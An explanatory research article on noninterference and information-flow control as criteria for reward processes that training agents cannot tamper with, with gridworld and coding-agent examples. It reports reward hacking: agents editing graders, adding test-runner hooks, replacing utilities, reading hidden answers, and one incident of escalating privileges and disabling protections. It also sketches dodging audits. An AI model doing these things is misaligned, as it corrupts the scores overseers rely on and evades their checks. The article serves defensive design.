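# Noninterference and information-flow control as formal criteria for tamper-proof reward channels

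## How rewards are computed and how an agent can tamper with them

Noninterference is a computer security property that holds when nothing one party does affects what some other part of the system holds or outputs. Information-flow control is the set of methods, such as labels on data and type systems for programs, that engineers use to track and restrict how parts of a system can influence each other. In training and testing AI agents, the aim would be to let an agent earn reward by doing its task without letting it influence the code that computes the reward or the trusted data that code uses. Researchers have worked on most parts of this problem, but nobody seems to have published a proof that a whole reward system satisfies noninterference.

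### The reinforcement-learning loop

Rewards belong to reinforcement learning, a way of training in which an agent learns from numerical scores. Sutton and Barto give the standard account in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is the learner and decision maker, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step t the agent receives some representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and chooses an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a number, the reward Rₜ₊₁, and finds itself in a new state, Sₜ₊₁. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Many tasks break into episodes, such as one game or one attempt at a programming problem, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of rewards to the end of the episode, which the textbook calls the return:

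Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … + R_T

A robot that collects empty cans might get a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Training shifts the policy towards behaviour that raises the expected return, whether or not the designer intended it.

The textbook treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This always includes the reward computation, because it "must be beyond [the agent's] ability to change arbitrarily". This is a convention for formulating the problem, and it does not protect an actual reward program stored on a disk the agent can write to.

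*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a notation in which the reward computation can itself change. It writes the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state and Θ stands for the parameters of the implemented reward function, which can vary over time. The parameters the designer intended are Θ⋆. The agent observes the reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ), while the reward that would track the real task is R(Sₜ; Θ⋆). (The paper indexes a reward by the state in which it arises, whereas the textbook numbers it one step after the action.) The next parameters, Θₜ₊₁, depend on the current parameters, the intended ones, the state and the agent's action. An action can therefore raise the observed reward either by improving the state, which is what the designer wants, or by changing the function that scores the state.

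### Tampering and gaming

A user who sets up a reward function assumes, often implicitly, that certain conditions will hold, such as that nobody will edit its source code and that the feedback used to train it will be honest. The user hopes that under these conditions the implemented function will match the intended one, either immediately or eventually. Everitt and colleagues define reward function tampering as the agent influencing the implemented function by causing one of these conditions to fail. One of their examples uses a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set the score directly.

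An agent can also corrupt the reward function's inputs while leaving the function itself unchanged. A reward function rarely has access to the state itself, so it works from observations and relies on their relationship to the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in this relationship is harmless, as when a robot turns its head and the camera turns with it. Reward-input tampering happens when the agent changes this relationship beyond the range the designer intended. For example, a self-driving car tampers with its reward input if it exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at the destination without driving there.

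Reward gaming needs neither, because the function itself assigns high reward to some states that the designer did not want, and the agent goes to those states. The terminology is a little unsettled. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from tampering, but later in the same paper they describe input tampering as a variety of gaming, because a reward function given misleading inputs rewards the wrong thing. The overlap disappears if "gaming" refers only to cases in which the whole reward process stays intact, and "tampering" refers to any unintended influence on that process. The process consists of the sensors, people, code and parameters that turn events into a number, and the place where that number ends up.

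Noninterference cannot address gaming because it restricts the routes by which an agent can affect its reward, and an agent that games the reward uses the route the designer left open on purpose. If the tests for a sorting function try only three lists, a program that returns the right answer for those lists and nonsense for all others will pass, with the tests and scoring code unchanged. Any restriction on influence that stopped this program would also stop honest ones. The remedy is better tests, as people who build secure graders acknowledge. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) puts weak acceptance conditions out of scope and leaves them to the task's author. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) points out that a run may respect every declared boundary and still exploit a weak criterion.

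This is a large exclusion, because agents can still game the reward when tampering is prevented. When Houlamy and colleagues let adversarial agents attack their hardened grader, it rejected 75% of the completed attempts, and most of the attempts it accepted exploited weak tests in the original tasks.

### A gridworld with rocks and diamonds

A gridworld is a small board of cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Researchers use gridworlds because they can write down every state and check exactly what an agent does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduces a suite of them, each with a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaved as intended.

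In the board that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and the designer wants diamonds in a goal area. The implemented reward at each step is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each of the two parameters is either +1 or −1 and appears as a tile on the board. When the agent steps on a parameter tile, that parameter flips. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters start out wrong, so the function rewards rocks. The designer assumes that the agent will not bypass the user tile and will stay off the parameter tiles.

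The incentive to break those assumptions is easy to compute. Suppose the board has one diamond and two rocks, and all three fit in the goal area.

| What the agent does | Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then gathers diamonds | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and gathers rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
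| Flips the diamond tile and gathers everything | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

The behaviour the designer wanted earns the lowest observed reward. An agent that maximises observed reward will flip the tile if it has enough steps to make up the reward lost on the detour. Everitt and colleagues say the optimal policy for a standard agent is to set both parameters to +1 and collect both kinds of object.

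When the agent on this board visits the user, it changes the reward parameters Θ, and the designer wants that to happen. A rule that the agent must never affect Θ would forbid this correction along with the tampering. An agent can also tamper by avoiding the user, and so avoiding a correction that would otherwise have come. Everitt and colleagues stress that nobody can identify tampering from the rules of such a world alone. Someone has to declare which tiles count as the reward function and which conditions should hold.

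In another version, which involves input tampering, the agent views only four cells at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to the view, and these fake objects stay there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering the whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

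### A coding agent and its hidden tests

Much current training of coding agents uses a setup described in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026). Developers take a public software repository as it stood before a known fix, give the agent a description of the problem, and hold back tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. The agent earns its reward by passing those tests.

In a simple example, an agent can edit files and run commands in its workspace, which is a copy of the repository. When the agent stops, the system collects its submission, the part of its work that the designer allows the reward to depend on. Here, the submission is the source files the agent changed. A scoring script, called the reward code, runs ten hidden tests against the submission and stores the fraction passed as the score, so seven passes give 0.7. The hidden tests and their expected answers are privileged inputs,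 which the reward code relies on and the agent should not be able to influence. The reward code, privileged inputs and stored score together are the protected items.

An agent that edits the script so that it always reports ten passes has tampered with the reward function. An agent can also tamper by bypassing the function and overwriting the stored score. Harder cases arise because the script must run the submitted code, so the agent's work can still affect the score after the agent has stopped. Houlamy and colleagues describe an attack on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which the submitted patch adds a configuration file for the test runner. A hook in that file overwrites the reported outcome of every test. This is input tampering through the submission, since the script correctly counts false results. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an agent replaced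 a download utility that the test set-up later called, and the replacement installed a test runner that always reported success.

Reward tampering is now a practical problem because agents routinely edit and run code in the same environment where it is graded. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) found that agents that had not been told to cheat tried to alter the evaluator in about half of the episodes, and that no attempt succeeded once the evaluator was locked. They tested two small open models on three tasks, so the rate may not carry over to frontier systems.

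### Secrecy and integrity

Security engineers distinguish integrity from confidentiality, but talk of "cheating" tends to conflate them. The *information security* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and confidentiality as preserving restrictions on access and disclosure. In a reward process, integrity concerns how the agent can affect the protected items, and confidentiality concerns what it can learn from them.

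The coding example needs integrity and secrecy in different places. The scoring script needs integrity, but anyone may read it. In Houlamy and colleagues' grader, the grading logic can be public, and only the hidden data and a random seed must stay secret. Expected answers need both protections. One of their tasks asks the agent to extend a small scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". An agent that finds "ace" in the test file can return that string without building the feature. The score is then worthless as a measure of skill, even though the agent has not violated integrity by changing anything it shouldn't.

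Gui's experiments are about secrecy in this sense. The agents worked on 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, in a read-only container with no network and with later commits removed from the repository's history. Nearly every model still looked for the answer. They searched the history for the official fix, then git's raw storage, then the whole disk for newer source code or leftover tests. These searches only read data, so a reward process with perfect integrity would not prevent them.

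Both kinds of breach can occur in one incident. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, five agents gained top-level privileges on part of the company's internal research systems. According to 字母榜's *AI作弊不稀奇，它还懂“抗拒从严，回家过年* (2026), a Chinese news account of OpenAI's report, some of them changed evaluation settings, which is a failure of integrity, and some read scoring code that they could not normally open, which is a failure of secrecy. One agent switched off a memory protection and said it was restoring the environment to its proper state. An unauthorized change to a setting that the scoring relies on breaches integrity even if the agent meant well.

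In practice, the integrity of a score can depend on keeping the expected answers secret. Houlamy and colleagues assume that submitted code may take over the entire test environment and return any output. Their verdict remains reliable because a separate component holds the expected answers, so forged output passes only if it happens to be correct.

### Being unable to tamper and having no reason to

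An agent may leave its reward process alone because it cannot reach it, or because it would gain nothing by tampering. Separate machines and restricted permissions limit the agent's reach. Changing what the agent tries to maximise can remove the incentive. For instance, an agent that judges its plans with its current reward function gains nothing from a future change to that function. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter prefer this second approach in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They grant that designers can isolate or encrypt a reward function, but do not expect such defences to hold indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most of them.

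The incentive approach works only if it is right about the agent. Any particular barrier may fail, but one that holds does so whatever training has done to the agent's aims. Exposure to exploits and an agent's inclination to use them are therefore separate questions, and they are measured differently. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) measured exposure in an audit that explicitly asked three frontier models to find exploits, and they produced confirmed ones in 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests of inclination by the safety firm Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Those figures count all reward hacking, of which tampering with the scorer is only one kind. The 0.8% rate is encouraging for one model in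 those scenarios, but it doesn't fix any exploitable task, and the next model given such a task may behave differently. Noninterference is a claim about exposure, so it has to hold even for an agent that is trying to break it.

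## Noninterference and integrity labels

A designer who claims that an agent cannot tamper with its reward has to compare what the reward process does under every way the agent might behave. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined this comparison for any parties sharing a computer. They had in mind military users with and without clearance for secrets, but the definition uses only actions and outputs, so it also applies to an agent and the code that scores it.

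### Deleting one party's actions

Rushby (1992) restates the definition for a machine with finitely many states in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*. The machine starts in a state s₀. Every action a belongs to one party, written dom(a). Taking action a in state s moves the machine to state step(s, a) and returns output(s, a). A policy lists which parties may influence which others.

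Take any sequence of actions α and any party v. Deleting from α every action by a party that may not influence v leaves a shorter sequence, purge(α, v). Write test(α, a) for the output of action a once the machine has worked through α from s₀. The machine satisfies noninterference if, for every α and every a,

test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a)

In other words, a party always gets the result it would have got if the parties forbidden to influence it had never acted.

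Suppose an agent and the reward code share a machine that stores a privileged input, the time limit for hidden tests. The policy lets the reward code influence the agent but not the reverse. The limit is 10 seconds in the states Short and Requested and 60 seconds in the state Long, and the machine starts in Short. The agent has one action, *request*. The reward code can *lengthen* the limit, *start* a new test or *check* the limit, and only *check* returns information.

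| Action | From Short | From Requested | From Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: *request* | Requested | Requested | Long |
| Reward code: *lengthen* | Long | Long | Long |
| Reward code: *start* | Short | Short in the safe version, Long in the leaky one | Long |
| Reward code: *check* | Short, returns 10 | Requested, returns 10 | Long, returns 60 |

The safe and leaky versions differ in one cell. In the safe version, *start* discards a pending request, so *check* returns 60 only if the reward code has used *lengthen*. Deleting the agent's requests never changes what *check* returns, so noninterference holds even though the agent changes the machine's state.

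In the leaky version, *start* grants a pending request. After *request* and then *start*, *check* returns 60. Purging the agent's action leaves only *start*, after which *check* returns 10, so the property fails. The definition covers sequences of every length because a tester who checked the limit right after *request* would have seen 10 and missed the problem.

Nobody can try infinitely many sequences, so proofs use what Goguen and Meseguer called an unwinding theorem. In Rushby's version, the prover sorts the machine's states into groups that look alike to a given party and then checks three conditions:

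- Output consistency: in states that look alike to a party, that party's actions return the same output.
- Step consistency: any action leads from two states that look alike to two states that look alike.
- Local respect: an action by a party that may not influence the observer leads to a state that looks the same as the one before it.

Rushby proves by induction on the length of α that these conditions are enough to guarantee noninterference. On the safe machine, Short and Requested are grouped as equivalent for the reward code, and all three conditions hold. On the leaky machine, the same grouping violates step consistency, because *start* leads from Short to Short but from Requested to Long. Putting Short and Requested in separate groups would violate local respect instead. Checking the twelve entries in the table therefore settles whether noninterference holds for all of the infinitely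 many sequences. Rushby also proves the converse, that every machine satisfying noninterference has some grouping that meets the conditions.

### Comparing two runs

An agent in training always does something, so it is often more natural to compare two runs in which it does different things than to compare a run with its absence. In this form, noninterference holds if, for every party v, every action a belonging to v and every pair of sequences α and β,

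purge(α, v) = purge(β, v) implies test(α, a) = test(β, a)

The two forms are equivalent. If deleting forbidden actions never changes an output, then α and β each give the same output as their common purged sequence, and so the same output as each other. The converse follows by taking β to be purge(α, v).

On the leaky machine, let α be *request* then *start*, and let β be *start* then *request*. Both purge to *start*, but *check* returns 60 after α and 10 after β. The agent makes one request in each run, so the difference comes entirely from the request's timing. On the safe machine, *check* returns 10 after both sequences.

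The two-run form is also the usual one for programs. *Violet* (Ascari, D'Osualdo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with some tiny examples. Let h be a number that the agent supplies and l an output that the designer wants to protect. One program sets v to h and then l to the remainder of h + v divided by 2. It always outputs 0, because h + h is even, so it satisfies noninterference even though its code uses h twice. Another program sets v to 0 and then computes l in the same way. It outputs the last binary digit of h, so it violates noninterference. The criterion is whether the output depends on the agent's input, not whether the code mentions that input.

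### Biba's integrity labels

Before Goguen and Meseguer worked on stopping secrets from flowing out, Kenneth Biba had written rules to stop bad data from flowing in. He wrote them as part of a US Air Force project to secure the Multics operating system, and they appear in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). One example in the report is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but in a national emergency the military's logistics programs depend on its accuracy. A single secrecy label cannot express the requirement that everyone be able to read the database but almost nobody be able to change it.

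Biba therefore gave every subject (an active element, such as a running process) and every object (a passive one, such as a file) a separate integrity level. Under the strict integrity policy:

- a subject may read an object only if the object's level is at least as high as its own;
- a subject may modify an object only if the object's level is no higher than its own;
- a subject may invoke another subject only if that subject's level is no higher than its own.

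Information therefore can never flow from one object to another at a higher level, even through a chain of subjects. Each subject in the chain reads from an object at or above its own level and writes to one at or below it, so no step can move the information to a higher level.

The report calls this policy the dual of the secrecy policy, because it uses the same rules with the order reversed. Two levels, trusted and untrusted, are enough for a reward process, and the only forbidden flow is from untrusted to trusted. Ray (2018) draws this two-label order in a lecture and shows that reversing it gives the secrecy order.

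| | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed flow | public → secret | trusted → untrusted |
| Forbidden flow | secret → public | untrusted → trusted |
| Noninterference | changing secret inputs never changes public outputs | changing untrusted inputs never changes trusted outputs |

Replacing "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted" turns a theorem about secret inputs and public outputs into one about the agent's inputs and the protected items. The agent that supplies untrusted inputs is the suspected attacker, whereas the person who supplies secret inputs is often the one whose secrets the system should protect.

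The direction of influence also matters. If the reward code outputs a deadline and the agent copies it into its notes, the notes will always match the deadline, but the agent has not influenced anything trusted. A test that looked only for correlation would raise a false alarm. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean makes a related criticism of nondeducibility, which is defined by what an observer could infer about secret inputs, calling it a theory of information sharing rather than information flow.

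Biba also proposed a low-water mark policy and a ring policy, though Young notes in *Foundations of Computer Security* that only strict integrity had much lasting influence. The other two are still useful for showing what strict integrity prevents. Under strict integrity, trusted reward code could not read the agent's submission at all. Under the low-water mark policy, it could read the submission, but its own level would then drop to untrusted and it could no longer write a trusted score. Under the ring policy, it could read the submission and still write the score, but it would be responsible for checking whatever it had read.

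None of these policies prevents reward gaming. In the MITRE report, a subsystem has integrity if it can be trusted to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not that code is good.

### Why file permissions are not enough

File permissions are a form of access control that specifies who may read and write each file. Suppose the agent may write to a shared build cache but has no access to the score file, while the reward code may read the cache and write the score. To save time, the reward code skips any test that the cache lists as already passed. The agent adds all ten hidden tests to that list and receives full marks without violating any file permissions.

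The MITRE report contains the same pattern. User A may write to a file that user B may read, and B may write to another file that A cannot access. The permission lists do not stop A's data from reaching that other file through B. Chong makes the general point in *Language-Based Security* that access control restricts who can access information but typically does not restrict what happens to it afterwards.

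Permissions can guarantee noninterference under extra conditions, which Rushby spells out. To protect reward code from an agent, the important condition on the permissions is that the agent may not alter any location the reward code can observe. The shared cache fails it. The system must also satisfy what Rushby calls the reference monitor assumptions:

- The output of an action depends only on locations that the acting party may observe.
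- If an action changes a location, the new value depends only on locations that the acting party may observe.
- An action changes only locations that the acting party may alter.

These assumptions are easy to break because real computers have state that no permission covers. For example, an agent might fill the disk with its own files, so that the reward code can't save a temporary file and falls back on a default score, even though the agent and the reward code never shared a file. The best-known secrecy model of the period, by Bell and La Padula, had a similar gap. Rushby explains that it controlled flows through the objects it covered, but not through its own access tables and other internal data.

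### Why one run cannot show a violation

Access control also differs from noninterference in what an observer can learn from a log. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) describe a system by the set of its traces, where a trace is the sequence of states in one run. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies the property if all the system's traces belong to that set. Access control is a trace property, since anyone can check the log of a single run for an operation that the requester had no right to perform.

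Noninterference, by contrast, cannot always be checked from a single log. Suppose a log contains *request*, then *start*, then a *check* that returns 60. The leaky machine produces this log because the agent's request took effect. Another machine, on which *start* always sets the long limit, produces the same log even though the request made no difference. A rule that uses only this log therefore cannot tell whether noninterference was violated. That depends on what the machine would have done if the agent had behaved differently, which the log does not record.

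Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, in effect the set of systems that a policy allows. For a deterministic machine, two finite runs are enough to refute noninterference if the agent behaves differently, everyone else behaves the same, and a trusted output differs. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty 2-safety if two finite runs are always enough to refute it. They prove that any such property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of two copies of the system running side by side, so ordinary proof methods can deal with noninterference. For a program, a prover can consider a run of the program followed by a run of a copy with all its variables renamed, and show that whenever the trusted inputs agree at the start, the trusted outputs agree at the end.

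Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018) point out in *Monitoring Hyperproperties* that standard monitoring, in which a tool watches a system run and raises an alarm, cannot handle properties such as noninterference. They build monitors that take in several runs, in parallel or one after another. Such a monitor can catch a violation if the two runs that together reveal it both occur. If it finds nothing, a violation may still exist in a pair that nobody has run. During training the agent produces only the runs it chooses, so a tester has to create the comparison runs on purpose.

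Some hyperproperties are even harder to monitor because they require every run to have a matching run. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) deals with cases where no monitor can reach a verdict from any finite observation, because the matching run could always come later.

### Termination and timing

A definition of noninterference rules out influence only on the outputs it lists, and it may not count whether a program finishes as an output. In an example from O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong's *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, relabelled here for integrity, a program reads a number from the agent, loops forever if the number is 0, and otherwise outputs 1. A termination-insensitive definition compares only runs that finish, and these all output 1, so it accepts the program even though the agent decides whether there is any output.

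According to TU Darmstadt's *Securing Interactive Programs*, a talk abstract, this tolerance allows a program to leak one bit if it produces output only at the end. If the program produces output as it runs, it can leak an unlimited amount, because the point at which it stops can carry information.

Even one bit of influence may be too much for a reward process. If the training code discards episodes that have no score, an agent that has done badly could submit code that hangs the reward code, and its failure would be left out of the average. The designer can close this gap in the definition by counting "no score" as a trusted output, so that any process in which the agent can cause that outcome violates noninterference.

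Time raises the same issue. O'Neill and colleagues leave it out of their model but note that they could include it by letting users observe a "tick" at each step. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) studies systems in which every party can see a common clock, so its definitions cover timing attacks. It shows that an algorithm can decide whether a finite-state system meets these definitions. If a reward includes a bonus for speed, or a slow test counts as a failure, time affects the score and the model has to include it. Including time does not close covert channels that the model leaves out.

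### Randomness

The formulas so far assume that the same actions always produce the same outputs. With random seeds or parallel threads, two runs can differ even if the agent does the same thing in both, so a harmless system would fail a direct comparison.

One response is to compare the sets of possible outputs. Generalised noninterference, as Clarkson and Schneider formulate it, requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. For integrity, this means that anything observable on the trusted side in one run must remain possible whatever the agent does.

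Possibilistic noninterference, which requires only that the agent's actions not change the set of possible trusted outputs, is too weak for rewards. O'Neill and colleagues describe a program that outputs 0 with probability 0.99 if its input is even and with probability 0.01 if it is odd. Both outputs are possible for any input, so the program meets this condition. But if the agent supplies the input, and an output of 0 earns a reward of 1 while the other output earns 0, the agent can raise its expected reward from 0.01 to 0.99 by choosing an even number instead of an odd one. Training increases expected reward, so it would favor that choice. The appropriate condition is probabilistic noninterference, under which every sequence of trusted outputs has the same probability whatever the agent does.

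Another weakness of comparing possibilities is that a proof about a design that leaves some choices open may not cover the finished code. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it passes. A program that always outputs the secret bit would leak it, yet still meet the specification, because the specification allows each of its runs. O'Neill and colleagues respond by requiring noninterference for every way of settling the open choices, although their model covers only choices that someone could have fixed before the run began.

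Checking the weaker property can also take more computation. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) compares how hard it is to check stored logs of many runs. If the logs form a graph without cycles, checking the deterministic version takes polynomial time, but checking the generalised version is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known.

### Agents that react to what they see

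The state-machine definition treats the agent's behaviour as a list of actions written in advance. In 1990 Wittbold and Johnson showed that a system can be safe against every such list and still be vulnerable to a user who reacts to what the system outputs. *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* (Clark and Hunt, 2008) presents the idea with two short programs, which can be recast as a lottery for audits.

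Suppose the reward process sends some episodes to a human auditor. It tosses a fair coin to get a bit x, takes a bit y from the agent, and orders an audit if x and y differ. If the agent has to fix y in advance, the chance of an audit is one half whatever it chooses. Every list of inputs therefore gives the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities.

If the process instead shows x to the agent before asking for y, the agent can copy x and never face an audit. It could also arrange an audit every time, so it controls the outcome completely. The process still passes a check over fixed lists, because an agent following a list ignores the coin. O'Neill and colleagues confirm that the equivalent program fails probabilistic noninterference if the user sees the coin and satisfies it if the user does not.

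Wittbold and Johnson's remedy, nondeducibility on strategies, replaces lists with strategies. A strategy is a function from everything a party has seen so far to its next input. For a learning agent with random choices, the condition adapted from O'Neill and colleagues is that for any two strategies σ and σ′, with everyone else's strategy held fixed, and for every finite sequence t of trusted outputs,

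Pr(t | σ) = Pr(t | σ′)

A reinforcement-learning policy is a strategy in this sense because it chooses each action based on what the agent has observed. A fixed list is the special case in which the policy ignores its observations. If avoiding audits leads to higher rewards, training can reinforce copying the coin even if the agent doesn't understand what the coin is for.

Clark and Hunt describe a user who leaks information just as innocently. A website gives Alice a "special offer" code, which is her own credit card number, encrypted. When she later types in the code to claim her discount, the site decrypts it and sends the number to Bob.

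Clark and Hunt prove that for a deterministic system, in a model that ignores timing, safety against fixed lists of inputs implies safety against strategies. Someone who knows such a system can work out its responses in advance, so reacting to them brings no advantage. The result covers the time-limit machine but few real reward processes, because most involve random seeds, parallel threads or human raters.

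The history that a learning agent's strategy depends on can also span many episodes, because earlier rewards have shaped the current policy. If a cache survives between episodes, a file the agent wrote in episode 3 could change its score in episode 40. An analysis of episode 40 alone would miss this effect, because it would treat the file as part of the starting state, and noninterference compares only runs that start from the same state. O'Neill and colleagues note this limit in their own definition and suggest modelling any starting values that a user controls as inputs from that user. A designer can therefore restore a clean state before every episode or treat the whole of training as a single run.

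## Stating noninterference for a reward the agent must still be able to earn

If the stored reward counts as a trusted output, noninterference requires the probability of each sequence of rewards to be the same whatever strategy the agent follows. But an agent that fixes more of a bug should get a higher reward than one that fixes less, and the definition forbids this as well as tampering.

### Why the plain property leaves nothing to learn

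The following argument is a short derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem. Let t = (r₁, …, r_T) be the rewards stored during one episode. The expected return of a policy π is

J(π) = the sum, over all possible t, of Pr(t | π) × (r₁ + … + r_T)

Under noninterference, Pr(t | π) is the same for every policy, so the expected return J(π) is too. A policy that repairs the repository has the same return as one that deletes it. Every policy is therefore optimal, and training does not select among them.

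Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, shows what this would look like in practice. The model attempts each task G times. Attempt i earns a reward rᵢ and gets an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all G rewards are equal, their standard deviation is zero, and GRPO sets every advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. Only a separate penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version can remain.

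Groups in which every attempt earns the same reward already occur by chance. If the model solves a task with probability p and each reward is 0 or 1, the probability that all G attempts earn the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G, according to *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026). With eight attempts, this is less than 1% for p = 0.5 but about 66% for p = 0.95. A deterministic reward process that satisfied plain noninterference would produce such a group every time. If the process had some randomness, rewards could differ between attempts, but the differences would be unrelated to what the agent did. The updates would then be noise that averages out to zero.

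A constant reward is at least hard to tamper with. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has no incentive to change its reward function if the function already gives the maximum reward in every state. Security alone is therefore easy to achieve, and a useful criterion must also leave the agent some influence over its reward.

### Allowing some influence but not the rest

Research on secrecy ran into the same difficulty. Sabelfeld and Myers's *A Model for Delimited Information Release* gives the example of a password checker, which has to reveal whether a guess was right. A program that publishes a company's average salary has to reveal something about the individual salaries. Both programs violate noninterference, though they do only what their owners want.

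In delimited release, the programmer marks the expressions that the program may reveal, such as an average. The program is secure if any two starting memories that agree on the public variables and on the marked expressions lead to the same public results. If the memories differ in the average, the public results may differ too.

The definition also catches programs that misuse the permission. Suppose two employees earn 2 and 3 in one memory, and 3 and 2 in another. The average is 2.5 in both, so a program that releases the true average publishes the same number. A second program first overwrites both salaries with the first employee's and then publishes "the average", which is now 2 in one case and 3 in the other. Both programs release the average with the same line of code. But the definition compares the averages of the original salaries, which are equal, so it rejects the second program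 for publishing different numbers.

Rushby instead handles permitted influence by naming which components may pass it on. In one example, messages may travel from the sensitive side of an encryption controller to the network side only through the encryption unit or a bypass for message headers. An action on the sensitive side may therefore affect the network side only if one of these two components acts in between. In a reward process, the intermediary could be the program that collects the submission. Such a policy would stop a leftover process from changing the score after collection. But it would not limit what the collector passes on, so a collector that copied an edited scoring script along with the source files would still comply. Rushby leaves the specification of the intermediaries' behavior as a separate problem.

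### Two weaker properties

Two weaker properties can fill this gap. Neither comes from a published source. Both adapt the two-run definition of noninterference, and the second has the same logical form as delimited release but applies to integrity instead of secrecy.

Fix everything outside the agent for one episode: the starting state, the hidden tests, the random seeds and the rules by which other people and programs respond. The agent's sequence of actions, α, then determines three things:

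- P(α), the protected items other than the stored reward, at every moment until the system stores the reward;
- sub(α), the submission;
- R(α), the stored reward.

Property A: for all α and β, P(α) = P(β).

Property B: for all α and β, if sub(α) = sub(β), then R(α) = R(β).

Both must hold however the designer fixes the outside conditions, which is stricter than comparing probabilities. In the audit lottery, for example, an agent that can't see the coin can't change the chance of an audit, but for any particular toss its choice still determines whether an audit happens.

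Under Property A, the agent cannot influence the reward code or the privileged inputs. Property A does not cover the stored reward, which has to vary with the quality of the work. Under Property B, the agent can influence the reward only through its submission. Equivalently, there is a function f such that R(α) = f(sub(α)) for every α.

In the coding example, the score is the fraction of ten hidden tests passed. X is a partial fix, and Y is a better one.

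| What the agent does | Submission | Scoring script | Stored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the partial fix | X | original | 0.7 |
| Writes the partial fix and edits the script to report ten passes | X | edited | 1.0 |
| Writes the partial fix and overwrites the stored score | X | original | 1.0 |
| Writes the better fix | Y | original | 0.9 |

Plain noninterference would require all four scores to be equal. Property A excludes the edited script, because it differs from the script in the honest run. It permits the overwritten score, because the script and the tests are intact. Property B excludes both, because submission X earns 0.7 in one run and 1.0 in these two. It does not restrict the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, which come from different submissions, so the agent can still learn from that difference.

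Property A is still needed because Property B requires only that the same submission always get the same score, even if that score is wrong. Suppose the submitted code deletes the three hidden tests it would fail, so the script runs seven tests and reports 7 out of 7. Every run with this submission scores 1.0, so Property B holds, but Property A fails because the hidden tests differ from those in other runs.

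However, Property A protects only the inputs the designer listed. If the shared build cache isn't listed as a privileged input, an agent can write false passes into it without violating Property A. Doing so still violates Property B, because the same source files earn different scores depending on the cache. Property A can also be stricter than necessary. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake in one of the script's comments violates it, even though no score changes.

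Neither property requires that good work can earn anything, and a constant reward satisfies both. A designer therefore has to check separately that the agent has at least one honest way to earn a reward, as Zheng and colleagues do in their model of the evaluation process.

### What to declare as the submission

The strength of Property B depends on what the designer counts as the submission. If the designer counts nothing, all action sequences have the same empty submission, so Property B requires the same reward for all of them and becomes plain noninterference. Sabelfeld and Myers likewise prove for secrecy that the two definitions coincide for programs with nothing to release. If the designer counts everything the agent did, Property B is trivially true and offers no protection.

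Real systems can come close to the second extreme. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes a method that copies a list of files into a separate sandbox and scores the agent's work there. The list is deliberately broad at first and usually includes the whole working directory. In one software-repair task, this let test files from the agent's workspace replace the genuine ones, until the method narrowed the list to the file the task asked the agent to fix.

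In that case the score was a function of the submission, since the submission included the tests. Property A would expose the problem only if the designer protected the tests that the script runs, not just the original copies. A list can also be too narrow. If an honest solution needs a new source file and the collector leaves it behind, the agent gets a low score for good work even though both properties hold.

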